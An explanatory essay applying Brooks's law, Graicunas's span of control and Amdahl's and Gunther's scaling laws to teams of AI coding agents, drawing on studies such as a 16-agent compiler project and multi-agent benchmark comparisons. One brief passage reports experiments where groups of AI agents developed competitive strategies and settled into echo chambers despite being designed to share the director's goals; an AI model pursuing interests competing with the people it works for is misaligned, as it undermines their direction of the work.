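# Brooks's law, chief programmer teams and span of control applied to teams of AI agents

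## Brooks, Mills and Graicunas, and what it means to lead AI agents

Brooks's law, the chief programmer team and the span of control are three ideas about how many workers can usefully share a task under one leader. Brooks's law and the chief programmer team come from the software industry of the 1960s and 1970s. The span of control, the number of subordinates one manager directs, comes from older writing on the management of armies and companies. All three describe people, but one person can now also set many AI agents to work on the same project at once. This again raises the question of how many agents one person can lead, and in what arrangement, before another agent adds more trouble than help.

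### OS/360 and the man-month

Frederick Brooks (1931–2022), an American computer scientist, joined IBM in 1956 and spent his first years there on hardware. He managed the development of the System/360 family of mainframe computers, and in 1964 he took charge of their operating system, OS/360. In *The Mythical Man-Month*, Brooks (1975) wrote that over 1,000 people worked on OS/360 at its peak, including programmers, writers, machine operators, clerks, secretaries and managers. The system took about 5,000 man-years of work from 1963 through 1966. It was late, needed more memory than planned, cost several times the estimate and did not perform well until several releases after the first. Customers used it widely, and by 1974 Brooks considered it reliable and reasonably efficient, so he did not regard it as a plain failure. But he traced most of its flaws to the design period of 1964 and 1965,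 when he was in charge, and took the blame for them.

Brooks left IBM in 1965 for the University of North Carolina. Thomas Watson Jr., then head of IBM, had asked him why programming is so hard to manage, and the book was his "belated answer". Its evidence is his own experience as a manager and his conversations with managers of other very large projects, and he offered it as a personal view.

Brooks's main objection was to the man-month, which he called a "dangerous and deceptive myth". Managers used this unit, the work one person does in a month, to estimate jobs. On paper, a job of 12 man-months could go to three people for four months or to twelve people for one month. The unit looks sound because the wage bill is the same either way. Brooks objected that cost depends on the number of people multiplied by the number of months, but progress does not. People and months are interchangeable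 only when workers can divide a task and then never need to communicate, as when they reap wheat or pick cotton. He thought systems programming was not even close to meeting that condition.

A small team can be too slow for a large system. Brooks calculated that even if people and months were interchangeable, a team of 200 would have needed 25 years to bring OS/360 to the state it had reached. He then imagined a team of ten excellent people, each seven times as productive as a mediocre programmer, and allowed another factor of seven because so small a team needs little communication. They would still need about ten years, by which time the product might be obsolete. Large systems therefore need many people, even though those people slow each other down. Brooks's best-known conclusion from this is Brooks's law, which states that adding people to a late software project makes it later.

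### Mills and Graicunas

Harlan Mills (1919–1996), an IBM Fellow, brought mathematical and statistical principles into software engineering, according to the IT History Society's *Harlan B. Mills*. He proposed giving each segment of a large job to a team in which one person, the chief programmer, designs and writes the core of the program and the others support that person. Brooks compared this to a surgical team. He saw it as a way to use many people and still keep what he called conceptual integrity, which a system has when all its parts follow one set of design ideas.

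Vytautas Andrius Graičiūnas (1898–1952), usually cited as V. A. Graicunas, was a Chicago-born engineer and management consultant who studied how many people one manager can direct. In "Relationship in Organization", a 1933 paper that Gulick, Urwick and colleagues (1937) reprinted in *Papers on the Science of Administration*, he counted the relationships among subordinates as well as those between each subordinate and the manager, and found that the total grows much faster than the number of people. He concluded that, except for routine work, one manager should direct at most five subordinates, and most probably only four.

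### Agents, contexts and directors

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps, using tools such as a file system and a terminal. The model only produces text. Software around it carries out the commands in that text, such as opening a file or running a test, adds the result to the model's input, and calls the model again. This continues until the task is done or something stops the loop. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *AI & Humans*, contrast such agents with an ordinary chatbot, which takes one question and gives one answer.

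A model's context is the text available to it at a given moment, including its instructions, the files it has opened and the output of the commands run so far. A context has a limited length. Agents do not share their contexts, so one agent's findings are unavailable to the others until a person or program sends them or stores them where the other agents will find them.

The director is the human who sets the agents' goals, answers their questions and accepts or rejects their work. Until recently a director usually had one agent. The software engineer Addy Osmani recalled in *The Code Agent Orchestra* (March 2026) that six months earlier most developers had worked with a single assistant, typing a request, waiting and reviewing the result. This is a practitioner's impression, not a survey finding. In *The future of agentic coding*, Osmani compares a person who guides one agent closely to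 a conductor working with a soloist, and calls the tools for running many agents in parallel "orchestrators".

Agents working on the same project need a way to avoid interfering with each other and to pass on results. Four methods are common, and directors combine them.

- Separate copies of the codebase. Programmers usually keep a project in Git, a system that records every change and can merge changes from several copies. Each agent works in its own copy and merges later. Simon Willison (2025), in *Embracing the parallel coding agent lifestyle*, had heard from engineers who worked this way, and from others who let several agents loose in the same copy.
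- Shared files. One agent writes down a result or a note, and another opens it when it needs it.
- Messages. Software places text from one agent directly into the context of another.
- A coordinator, which is an agent that assigns work to other agents and combines their results.

Claude Research, a product of the AI company Anthropic, combines a coordinator with shared files. As Schneier and Sanders describe it, a lead agent divides a question among sub-agents and can order another round of searching if the results are not good enough. The sub-agents write their results to a common file system, so the lead agent does not have to read them in full.

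### Sixteen agents and a C compiler

*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, written by Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini in February 2026, describes a project with no coordinator. Carlini set 16 agents running on the model Claude Opus 4.6 to write a C compiler from scratch. A compiler translates source code into instructions for a processor. Carlini wanted this one to be able to build the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system.

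Each agent had its own copy of the code in its own container, a sealed-off environment on the computer. To claim a task, an agent wrote a small text file into a shared folder, and if two agents claimed the same task, Git forced the second to pick another. When an agent finished, it merged the other agents' changes into its copy, sent the result to the common version and deleted its claim. The software then started a new session in a fresh container. The agents exchanged no messages, and each usually took up the next most obvious problem.

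Carlini gave some agents standing jobs, such as merging duplicate code, making the compiler faster or writing documentation, and let the others choose their own work. He set parts of the design at the start, then put most of his effort into the agents' environment. He looked for good test suites, watched for mistakes and wrote new tests to catch them. When new features began to break old ones late in the project, he added automatic checks to prevent this. He still directed the agents, though from a distance, because his tests determined what counted as finished.

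Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, at a cost of just under $20,000, the agents produced 100,000 lines of code that can build Linux for three families of processor. Brooks mentions a reported rate of 1,000 statements a year for programmers in industrial teams. At that rate, the code would have taken a hundred man-years. This comparison overstates the agents' output, because a line of modern code is a different unit from a 1960s statement, and because Brooks reckoned that a tested, documented product that works as part of a larger system costs nine times as much as a program that runs for its author. Carlini's compiler lies somewhere between the two. It passes 99% of most compiler test suites, but it has no dependable assembler or linker of its own, and its output runs less efficiently than that of GCC, an established compiler, with all of GCC's optimisations switched off. Chris Lattner,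 whose work includes the compilers LLVM and Clang, reviewed the code and was generally impressed. One point Willison (2026) took from the review, in *The Claude C Compiler*, is that design and stewardship become more important as AI automates implementation.

While hundreds of separate tests were failing, 16 agents were better than one because each could work on a different test. But compiling the Linux kernel was a single task. Every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes, so the extra 15 agents contributed nothing. Carlini then added a test that compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and the rest, chosen at random, with the agents' compiler. Each failure could then be traced to a small set of files, so the agents could work on different bugs and make progress again.

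### How agents differ from employees

A director can copy an agent, whereas a company has to recruit. Schneier and Sanders write that an agentic system can enlist as many workers as it needs and onboard them instantly. But each copy still needs time to learn the project, because it starts with no memory of it. Carlini's agents began every session with no knowledge of earlier ones and spent significant time finding out where things stood, so he had them keep extensive notes and progress files. The software developer Wes McKinney, who runs many coding agents in parallel, likewise describes a virtual team with no persistent memory and no shared understanding of the system it is building. Unlike an employee who has spent a year on a codebase, an agent starts each session with only its training and what it finds on file.

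Agents partly make up for this by reading fast. Carlini's agents read 2 billion tokens, the word fragments in which language models process text, and wrote 140 million. They read about a million tokens per session, more than the length of *War and Peace*, although much of that was probably the same text reread at each step. Reading fast does not enlarge the context, however, so Carlini had his tests print only a few lines and send the rest to log files, to keep useless text from crowding out what the agents needed.

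Employees also have personal ambitions, which Graicunas blamed for much muddled organisation. He said subordinates seek direct access to the highest superior they can reach because it brings status and promotion, and superiors collect departments to enhance their prestige. An AI agent has no career and is designed to have no interests that compete with the director's, but the design can fail. Schneier and Sanders point to experiments in which groups of AI agents playing a game together developed competitive as well as cooperative strategies, and to another in which thousands of agents talking to each other settled into echo chambers. Some of the problems Graicunas saw in groups may therefore remain even when no one is seeking promotion.

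The last difference is a disadvantage for agents. Sixteen employees learned their trade in different places, but sixteen copies of one model had the same training, so if one misreads something, the others probably will too. This is an inference from the fact that they are copies. The kernel episode isn't evidence for it, because the bug the agents all hit was blocking their way, and sixteen human programmers would have hit it too. If the inference holds, approval from a second agent running on the same model is worth less than approval from a second person.

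### Where a limit can come from

Brooks, Mills and Graicunas each described a limit on what a group under one leader can do. Whether each part of their theories applies to AI agents depends on what causes the limit.

Some of it may come from the limitations of human workers, who learn slowly, talk slowly and compete for rank. Agents could avoid such limitations or have others instead, such as a lack of memory.

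Some of it may come from the structure of the work. Brooks's example is that bearing a child takes nine months, no matter how many women are assigned. Copying and fast reading don't shorten such a task. Carlini got his agents moving again by dividing the work differently, without changing the agents.

Some of it may also come from the person in charge, who is still human. Willison at first doubted that running several agents was worthwhile, because he had to review what they wrote and found it tough to keep up with even one. McKinney adds that separate agent sessions may produce contradictory plans, which a human then has to reconcile. Faster agents do not ease this limit and may well tighten it, because they give that person more to read and decide.

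Most of the evidence on agent teams comes from software, where a test can often show within minutes whether a piece of work succeeds. Much research has no such test, so applying findings about agents writing a compiler to agents doing research is extrapolation.

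## When extra workers speed up a task and when they do not

How much an extra worker helps depends mainly on the task. Brooks sketched four typical curves of the time a task takes against the number of people working on it. He did not base them on measurements.

If workers can divide a task completely and never need to talk, two of them take half as long as one, and ten take a tenth. Each extra worker saves less time than the last, so going from ten to eleven saves far less than going from one to two. If workers cannot divide the task at all, adding more of them saves no time. Brooks thought this was true of many software tasks because debugging is sequential. A programmer often cannot see one fault until somebody has fixed another that hides it.

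The other two curves describe work that people can divide but have to talk about. Newcomers need training, and everyone has to fit their parts together. If this takes little effort, the curve still falls, though less than it would if doubling the workers halved the time. If the parts depend on each other in complicated ways, the curve falls and then rises, because each further worker eventually adds more communication than they save in labour. Brooks put building software systems in the last group.

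Brooks derived two limits from the curves. The steps that must happen in order determine how many months a project takes, and the number of independent subtasks determines how many people can usefully work on it. A manager can plan for fewer people over more months, but Brooks thought no workable schedule has more people over fewer months.

How much extra workers help can change during a project. The work on Carlini's compiler was almost fully divisible at first. When the agents moved on to compiling the Linux kernel, adding more of them didn't speed up the work until Carlini found a way to divide that job too.

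### Amdahl's law

A formula for partly divisible tasks already existed when Brooks wrote. Gene Amdahl, an architect of IBM's System/360 computers, published the argument behind it in a 1967 paper about computers with several processors. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) applies the formula to teams of AI agents.

Suppose that one worker needs one unit of time for a task, and that workers can divide a share p of it among themselves. The rest, 1 − p, takes as long as ever. A team of s workers finishes the divisible part in p/s. The speed-up, which is the time one worker needs divided by the time the team needs, is therefore:

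S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

| Workers (s) | Speed-up if p = 0.95 | Speed-up if p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.90 | 1.33 |
| 5 | 4.17 | 1.67 |
| 10 | 6.90 | 1.82 |
| 100 | 16.8 | 1.98 |
| No limit | 20 | 2 |

If a share p of the work can be divided among workers, the speed-up can never exceed 1/(1 − p), however many workers join. When 95% of the work is divisible, ten workers are about seven times as fast as one, and a hundred are just under 17 times as fast. When half the work is divisible, five workers already get most of the possible gain.

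Adding copies of an agent does not raise this ceiling, since it only increases s. Faster agents do not raise it either if they speed up both parts of the task equally. The work gets done sooner, but a team has the same advantage over a single agent as before. To raise the ceiling, a director has to make more of the work divisible, as Carlini did with the kernel. The director's own reading and approving are also indivisible work if agents have to wait for them.

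### Gunther's universal scalability law

In Amdahl's formula, an extra worker may not speed up a task but can never slow it down, so the formula cannot produce Brooks's rising curve. The computer scientist Neil Gunther added a term that makes a slowdown possible. *Why Adding More AI Agents Makes Your Team Slower*, by the programmer mempko, traces the idea to the large servers of the 1990s, which got faster up to about 8 or 12 processors and then slowed down. The processors shared one memory and kept private copies of parts of it. Whenever one processor changed something, it had to send the others a notice to discard their copies, and these notices jammed the connection between them.

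Gunther's universal scalability law gives the speed-up of N workers as:

S = N / (1 + a(N − 1) + bN(N − 1))

Here a reflects the time spent waiting for anything that only one worker can use at a time, and b reflects the time each pair of workers spends staying consistent with each other. When b = 0, the formula is Amdahl's law, and a is the indivisible share, 1 − p. The last term in the denominator grows roughly with the square of the team size, while the numerator, N, grows only in proportion to it. Once the last term dominates, doubling the team roughly halves the speed-up.

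The reason is easier to see in terms of time. Turning the formula upside down gives the time a team needs as a share of the time one worker needs:

T = (1 − a)/N + a + b(N − 1)

The first part shrinks as more workers share it, the second stays the same, and the third grows with every worker. All of Brooks's shapes follow from this. If a and b are both zero, time falls in proportion to the number of workers. If a is 1 and b is zero, it does not fall at all. A small a makes the curve shallower, and any b above zero eventually turns it upwards. The time is shortest when:

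N = √((1 − a)/b)

Beyond the best size, the team gets slower. At (1 − a)/b workers, which is the square of the best size, it is no faster than one worker.

For a setup with four agents, mempko used a = 0.12 and b = 0.032. These values give a best team size of √(0.88/0.032), or about 5.2. Five workers are 2.36 times as fast as one, eight are 2.20 times as fast, and sixteen are only 1.53 times as fast. A team of 28 would be slightly slower than a single worker. With the same a, Amdahl's law would give sixteen workers a speed-up of 5.7. Doubling the best size would require cutting b to a quarter of its value.

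These numbers illustrate the formula but are weak evidence about agents. mempko estimated *a* from records of past work, chose *b* by judgement, and projected the result for eight agents without measuring it. The four agents also worked on separate codebases, so *b* represents the overhead of one person switching between them, not communication between agents.

### Twenty subtasks and up to five agents

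Mieczkowski and colleagues tested Amdahl's law on teams of one to five agents. Each team ran on a single model, either Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2, and had to write one of three programs: a library of mathematical functions, an analysis of sales data, or a tool for drawing vector graphics. Every program was already divided into 20 subtasks, each a single function with a description and tests provided. The agents therefore did not have to work out how to split up the program, which is often the hard part of a real project.

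The researchers varied how many subtasks formed a chain, in which each function relied on the one before it. The chain had 2 subtasks in the highly parallel version, 10 in the mixed version and 16 in the highly serial version, and the remaining subtasks were independent. The researchers assumed that the shares of work that could be divided among agents were 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, respectively. Amdahl's law gives speed-ups of 3.57, 1.67 and 1.19 for a team of five agents with these shares. The researchers ran every combination five times.

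In the first experiment, a program assigned the subtasks before work began and gave the whole chain to one agent. As predicted, teams sped up most on the highly parallel programs, less on the mixed ones and almost not at all on the highly serial ones. But even on the highly parallel programs, the overall speed-up was only 2.19, significantly less than Amdahl's law allows. Most of the shortfall came from the GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash teams. The Claude teams on their own did not fall significantly short.

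The teams had more room for improvement than this comparison suggests. Amdahl's law assumes that everyone else waits while the indivisible part gets done, but these agents could work on independent subtasks while one of them worked through the chain. If all subtasks took equally long, five agents could do four each and finish a highly parallel program five times as fast as one agent. On a mixed program, two agents could halve the time if one took the chain and the other took the rest, although Amdahl's law predicts a speedup of only 1.33 times. Something other than the dependencies was therefore slowing the teams down. One possible cause is that the agents worked in rounds, and each round lasted until the slowest agent had replied.

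In the second experiment, the agents chose their own subtasks and sent each other messages. The median speed-up across all runs was 0.88, compared with 1.36 for assigned work, so the typical self-organised team was slower than a single agent.

These agents edited the same file at the same time, replaced files that a teammate had written in an earlier round, and started writing functions before the functions those depended on existed. In one run, three agents claimed the first subtask at once, a function for formatting numbers, and one planned to round to two decimal places and another to three. The median number of failed tests during a run was 19, compared with 4 when work was assigned.

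Self-organised teams lost less time to slow members, because a fast agent could pick up subtasks that a slow one had not reached. Mieczkowski and colleagues measured how much longer the slowest agent took than the average agent in each round. The median difference was 1.42 seconds in self-organised teams and 2.64 seconds in teams with assigned work. With assigned work, the delay was longer on mixed and serial programs, where one slow agent holds up every step that depends on its work. The time that self-organised teams saved was too small to make up for the collisions.

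The true gap between the two arrangements is probably wider than the medians show. When a run did not finish within a set number of rounds, the researchers repeated it up to twice and left it out if it still failed. All 91 repeats were of self-organised teams. In both experiments, a subtask counted as complete when an agent reported it done, and the software did not check that the finished code passed its tests.

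These results also do not show that a team needs a leader. The program that assigned the work had a complete list of the dependencies, whereas a human director or a coordinator would first have to discover them and might get them wrong. Agents can choose their own work successfully in other conditions, as Carlini's did with separate copies of the code and far more tasks to choose from. With five agents and twenty subtasks, two agents are much more likely to choose the same one.

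The best coding agents lose nearly half their capability when they work in pairs, according to the computer scientist Diyi Yang, senior author of the research described in Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork*. She blames a lack of social intelligence rather than coding skill. The better results with assigned work suggest that a director can avoid part of this problem by dividing the job well beforehand, so that the agents have less to negotiate.

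### What the extra speed costs

A team of agents can finish a task sooner than a single agent but use too many extra tokens to be worthwhile. Mieczkowski and colleagues found that when agents were assigned their work, token use and speed rose roughly in proportion overall, so a team that worked twice as fast typically used about twice as many tokens. The exception was highly serial programs, on which teams used on average 5.83 times as many tokens as a single agent and were only 1.13 times as fast. In self-organised teams, token use grew with team size but speed did not.

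Part of this waste came from agents with nothing to do. The software called every agent in every round, so those waiting for a teammate kept writing messages. In one run with Gemini, 45% of the replies served no purpose, and some just congratulated the teammate who held all the remaining subtasks. Calling only the agents with work to do would avoid much of this waste.

In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) had teams of 1 to 32 agents build eight web applications, such as an online shop and a library system. The total number of tokens, which the director pays for, kept rising as the team grew, although the number per agent was lowest at about eight agents. The average per agent falls whenever an added agent uses fewer tokens than the others did on average, even if it contributes nothing. This part of the study did not measure speed or quality,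 so the low average at eight agents is no reason to prefer eight agents to one.

### When a team gets more right

A director may also use a team in the hope of better results, even if the work finishes no sooner. *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) compared the performance of single agents and teams given the same instructions, tools and total computing budget. The members of a team therefore shared a budget that a single agent had to itself.

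The study, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, covered 260 configurations, drawn from six benchmarks, three families of model and five arrangements. One arrangement was a single agent. The other four were teams:

- agents that worked separately, after which the software put their results together without comparing them
- agents under a coordinator, which divided the work and checked the results
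- agents that debated as equals
- agents under a coordinator that could also talk to each other directly

The preprint *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports results for each benchmark. In financial analysis, teams with a coordinator succeeded 63% of the time and single agents 35%. On PlanCraft, a set of planning problems from the game Minecraft, every kind of team did worse than a single agent. Single agents succeeded 57% of the time, the best kind of team 35%, and teams whose agents worked separately 17%. Averaged over all benchmarks and kinds of team, using a team instead of a single agent lowered performance by only 0.3%.

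Records of individual runs help explain the difference. To make a wall in Minecraft, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials into place and crafted the wall. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to craft the wall, although only the third job was necessary. In the financial tasks, one agent could read news and regulations while another read company filings and a third looked at operations, and the coordinator then combined their findings. Brooks's distinction between divisible and sequential work therefore applies to how often agents succeed as well as how long they take.

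Across the benchmarks, the most reliable predictor of whether a team would help was how well a single agent did alone. Additional agents were unlikely to improve the result once a single agent's success rate exceeded about 45%, according to the preprint. A plausible reason is that a strong agent leaves few failures for a team to correct, while coordination still uses part of the same budget. Kim and colleagues checked this threshold on SWE-bench Verified, which consists of real faults in published software, and Terminal-Bench, which consists of command-line jobs. In 15 of 16 cases (94%), it correctly predicted whether a team would do better than a single agent.

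Kim and colleagues call the 45% threshold a "practical selection rule rather than a universal scaling principle", and the statistics in the preprint justify this caution. The threshold is calculated from two estimated effects. The first, the basic effect of adding agents, is so uncertain that it could be zero. The second is no longer statistically significant once the analysis accounts for all the data coming from only six benchmarks. Each of the 16 checks used just 20 tasks, so the margin of error is about 20 percentage points. The rule also has exceptions, such as WorkBench, a set of office tasks on which single agents scored 63%, well above the threshold, and debating teams still did slightly better, at 66%.

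The researchers also fitted a formula to predict success rates from the model, the task and the arrangement. It explained about 37% of the variation among configurations left out of the fitting (cross-validated R² = 0.373), or about 41% with a measure of model ability based on the same benchmarks (R² = 0.413). In the preprint, a much simpler formula with only the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents reached an R² of 0.360, so detailed measurements of coordination added little. The full formula was better at choosing between arrangements, and picked the best one for 87% of the configurations left out. It is therefore more useful for deciding which arrangement to try on a familiar kind of task than for predicting how well that arrangement will do.

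Most of these teams had three or four agents. In the preprint's smaller test with up to nine, teams running on Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents, while teams running on the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro under a coordinator gained little beyond five. The newest models in the study date from 2025, and models have improved a great deal since. If the threshold holds for newer models, a team now helps with fewer of these benchmark tasks and is mainly worth trying on work that a single agent usually fails at.

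The 45% rule may not hold everywhere. Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, tested it in about 7,950 customer-service conversations with a simulated customer. Their teams had a coordinator, an agent that used the database and an agent that advised on company policy. In the two cases where a single agent did badly enough for the rule to predict a gain, the team did 13 and 22 percentage points worse than the single agent. Without a limit on tokens, the team at best matched the single agent, while using 5.5 times as many tokens.

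The design of these teams was partly to blame. The coordinator never saw the descriptions of the database tools, and the database agent exactly followed only about a quarter of the coordinator's orders to change data. Results also depended on the model that played the customer. In one case, replacing it turned a tie into a 10-point gain for the team. But a conversation is also largely sequential. Nobody can act on information until the customer gives it, so extra workers have little to do.

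### One agent with a team's budget

Five agents normally use more computation than one, and extra computation helps a single agent too, so a fair test has to separate the effect of adding agents from the effect of adding computation. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning...*, Tran and Kiela (2026) gave single agents and teams the same number of thinking tokens, which make up the text a model writes while working towards an answer. The questions required multi-hop reasoning, which means linking several facts to reach an answer. According to Yang and Shi's summary, the single agent was best or tied for best at every budget except the smallest.

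Tran and Kiela also argue that, in theory, a single agent that uses its context perfectly is at least as efficient as any team with the same thinking budget. Intuitively, one agent has all the information in view, whereas a message between agents can at best preserve what the sender knew. Real models have limited contexts and do not use long ones perfectly, so a team may still do better when there is too much material for one agent to handle well.

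Many reported gains from teamwork disappear when the single agent also gets several tries. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, audited nine studies and found 123 comparisons in which a team beat a single answer from a single agent. In 53 of these, the team no longer won once the agent could answer several times and submit its most common answer. In one study, five agents debated. A single answer was right 67.0% of the time and the debate 71.5%, but a simple vote among five separate answers was right 74.7% of the time, so the discussion made the five answers less useful.

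Agents can learn from each other only if they start with different information. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves that if all agents receive the same material, their messages cannot add information about the answer, although the extra thinking may still help. Agents that search different sources, like those in Claude Research, can meet this condition, but they also have to share the right facts and interpret them correctly. In an experiment that divided the evidence among several agents, their debates did worse than random guessing among four options.

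A team may finish sooner than a single agent with the same total budget because it can do some of its thinking in parallel. A single agent that thinks five times as long may keep the director waiting five times as long. A director in a hurry may reasonably choose the team even if it is no more accurate.

### Why copies count for less than their number

A vote among several agents works best when they make different mistakes. Copies of one model may well make the same mistakes because they share the same training. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) measures how much copies repeat each other. The title refers to Maximilien Ringelmann, whose 1913 study found that people each pull less hard as their group grows. Agents do not slacken this way, but an agent that repeats the others adds nothing to a vote.

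Pollsters face the same problem when they question several members of each household. Relatives tend to resemble each other, so a thousand such replies are worth fewer than a thousand independent ones. Bertalanič and Fortuna use the standard correction for this. If N agents have answers with a correlation of ρ, they are worth as much as this number of independent agents:

effective team size = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

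If ρ is 0, every agent counts in full. If ρ is 1, the whole team counts as one agent. Since the correlation can change as a team grows, Bertalanič and Fortuna describe it with two parameters:

ρ = c / N^β

The parameter c sets the general level of correlation, and β determines how fast the correlation falls as the team grows. If β is 0, the correlation never falls, and the effective team size cannot exceed 1/c. If β is between 0 and 1, the effective size keeps growing, but more and more slowly. At β = 0.25, doubling the effective size of a large team takes about sixteen times as many agents. The effective size grows in proportion to the team only if β is 1 or more.

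In the main experiments, up to 30 copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, answered the same question and then debated it. On difficult multiple-choice questions from several subjects, c was 0.85 and β was 0, so 30 agents counted as only about 1.2. Results were similar on graduate-level science questions. On mathematical word problems, where agents could give any number as an answer, 30 of them counted as about 1.8. Debate had made the agents much more alike on these problems. When they instead reconsidered their own answers without seeing anyone else's, β was higher, at about 0.25, and 30 agents counted as about six.

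On the multiple-choice questions, the agents' answers were alike even without any communication, with c at 0.93 for the mixed subjects and 0.86 for the science questions. These measurements contradict Bertalanič and Fortuna's own claim, elsewhere in the paper, that independent answers have no correlation by construction.

A single agent answered no more than about 30% of the science questions correctly. If copies nearly always agreed and were usually wrong, they must often have given the same wrong answer. This supports the suspicion that copies of one model share many of their errors.

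Using a larger version of the same model, Qwen2.5-32B, did not solve the problem. c rose on all three sets of questions, to as much as 0.97, perhaps partly because better models are right more often and therefore agree more often. Mixing models from three companies did lower c. On the mixed subjects it fell from 0.85 to 0.54, which raises the largest possible effective team from 1.2 to 1.9. On the mathematical problems it fell from 0.57 to 0.35, which raises that limit from 1.8 to 2.9. The effective team size was still limited because β stayed close to 0.

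Adding agents may even lower accuracy. In *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), teams of Qwen2.5-72B agents answered 60.78% of algebra questions correctly with two agents, 72.55% with four and 64.71% with eight. The paper attributes the drop to coordination overhead, because it persisted when the researchers held context length fixed. But these percentages match 31, 37 and 33 correct answers out of 51. If the test had only 51 questions, the drop from four agents to eight was a difference of four answers and could easily be chance.

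The low effective team sizes apply to agents that all answer the same question, so they matter when a director uses agents to vote on an answer or review each other's work. Sixteen agents that fix sixteen different bugs do not duplicate each other's work, even if they think alike. For a review, a model from another company is probably a better check than a copy of the agent that did the work, though this is an extrapolation from experiments with exam questions and mostly small models.

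## The cost of bringing in a new worker, and why late projects get later

Brooks's law is that adding manpower to a late software project makes it later. It applies when a manager discovers partway through a project that the team is too slow and wants to enlarge it. Brooks admitted to "oversimplifying outrageously" in stating the law, but he supported it with a worked example that shows where the extra effort goes.

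### Two more people for a late project

Suppose a manager estimates a task at 12 man-months, assigns three people to it for four months and sets a milestone for the end of each month. The team takes two months to reach the first milestone instead of one. If only this first part was harder than expected, 9 man-months of work remain. The three people would need another three months and finish one month late. Finishing on time would take 4.5 people for the remaining two months, so the manager adds two people.

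The two newcomers have to learn the technology, the goals, the overall strategy and the plan of work, and one of the three experienced people has to teach them. If this takes a month, it uses 3 unplanned man-months, two from the newcomers and one from their teacher. Meanwhile, the other two experienced people complete 2 man-months of the planned work. At the end of the third month, 7 man-months of work remain, and five trained people have one month to do it.

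Brooks names two more losses but gives no figures for them. The manager has to divide the task into five parts instead of three, which wastes some finished work. The system test also takes longer, because the team must test the parts together in all expected combinations, and more parts make more combinations. Brooks already allowed half the schedule for testing and only a sixth for writing code. He concluded that well over 7 man-months of work would remain, and that the product would be just as late as if nobody had joined. A manager who then sees another missed milestone may add still more people and repeat the cycle.

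This conclusion depends heavily on the two losses without figures, which are redividing the work and testing for longer. If training were the only loss, five people would finish the remaining 7 man-months in 1.4 months, and the project would end after 4.4 months. That would miss the deadline, but by more than two weeks less than the original team would. The larger team is as late as the smaller one only if the other two losses add another 3 man-months.

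### When newcomers cost more than they contribute

Brooks did not write a formula for the law, but his arithmetic works for any team. Let W be the work that remains, n the number of people already on the project and m the number of newcomers. Training takes a time t and occupies k of the experienced people. X is the loss from dividing the task again and testing for longer. If everyone can share the remaining work, the newcomers delay the project when:

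(m + k)t + X > W × m/n

The left side is the work lost by adding the newcomers. The right side is the work they could do in the time the old team would take to finish alone, if they needed no training. In Brooks's example, training takes (2 + 1) × 1 = 3 man-months and the newcomers could contribute 9 × 2/3 = 6, so the project gets later only if X exceeds 3.

As a project nears its end, the remaining work, W, shrinks but the training time stays the same. With a month of training and no other losses, two newcomers would delay this team if they joined with less than 4.5 man-months of work left, which is the last month and a half. Managers often notice a delay only around then. *On the Utility of Historical Project Statistics for Cost and Schedule Estimation* (Abdel-Hamid, 1990) reports from field studies that managers typically measure early progress by the resources spent, so their status reports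 repeat the plan.

Brooks also considered a worse case, in which the manager had underestimated every part of the task by half. Then 18 man-months remain, and the manager needs six more people to finish on time. Brooks left the calculation to the reader, but he had no doubt that repeated hiring would produce a poorer product, and later, than keeping the original three people and setting a new schedule. The formula gives little support to this for a single round of hiring. Even if all three experienced people spend a month teaching, training takes 9 man-months, while the newcomers could contribute 36. The other losses, including communication among nine people, would have to exceed 27 man-months, which is more than all the work that remains.

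### Simulations and real projects

Brooks (1995) revisited the law in *The Mythical Man-Month after 20 Years*. He thought the best study of it was a 1991 book by Tarek Abdel-Hamid and Stuart Madnick, who simulated software projects on a computer. They concluded that adding people to a late project always makes it more expensive but does not always make it later. Adding people early is much safer than adding them late, because newcomers slow the work at first and the project takes weeks to make up for this.

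The calculation above gives the same pattern. If training is the only loss, the project ends sooner, but the five people spend 12 man-months on work that would have taken three people 9 man-months.

The simulation described in Abdel-Hamid's 1990 paper contains more than 100 causal links, which he drew from a field study of project managers in five organisations. New and experienced staff are modelled as separate groups, because newcomers produce less and take up the time of those who train them. Managers in the simulation weigh the deadline against the stability of the team and hire no more people than they think the experienced staff can absorb.

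To check the simulation, Abdel-Hamid compared it with a NASA project to write control software for a satellite. NASA planned for 16,000 instructions, 1,100 man-days of work and 320 working days. The finished system had 24,400 instructions and took 2,200 man-days and 380 working days. The software had to be ready 90 days before launch, so NASA kept hiring until late in the project, and the simulation reproduced this. The figures cannot show whether the late hiring helped or hurt, since nobody knows how long the smaller team would have taken. Abdel-Hamid used simulations partly because a researcher can rerun the same project and change one thing.

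Brooks also describes a simpler model by Richard Stutzke, who tested it on a real project that had fallen behind midway. The project's managers doubled the staff and still met the original schedule. This is one clear exception to the law. For such cases, Stutzke advised choosing newcomers who will work within the existing process and not try to improve it.

Neither model includes the effort of dividing the work again, which Brooks had often found considerable. His own example depends on that effort, so both models may make late hiring look safer than it is. Brooks stood by the law as a "zeroth-order approximation", a rule of thumb to stop managers from adding people by reflex.

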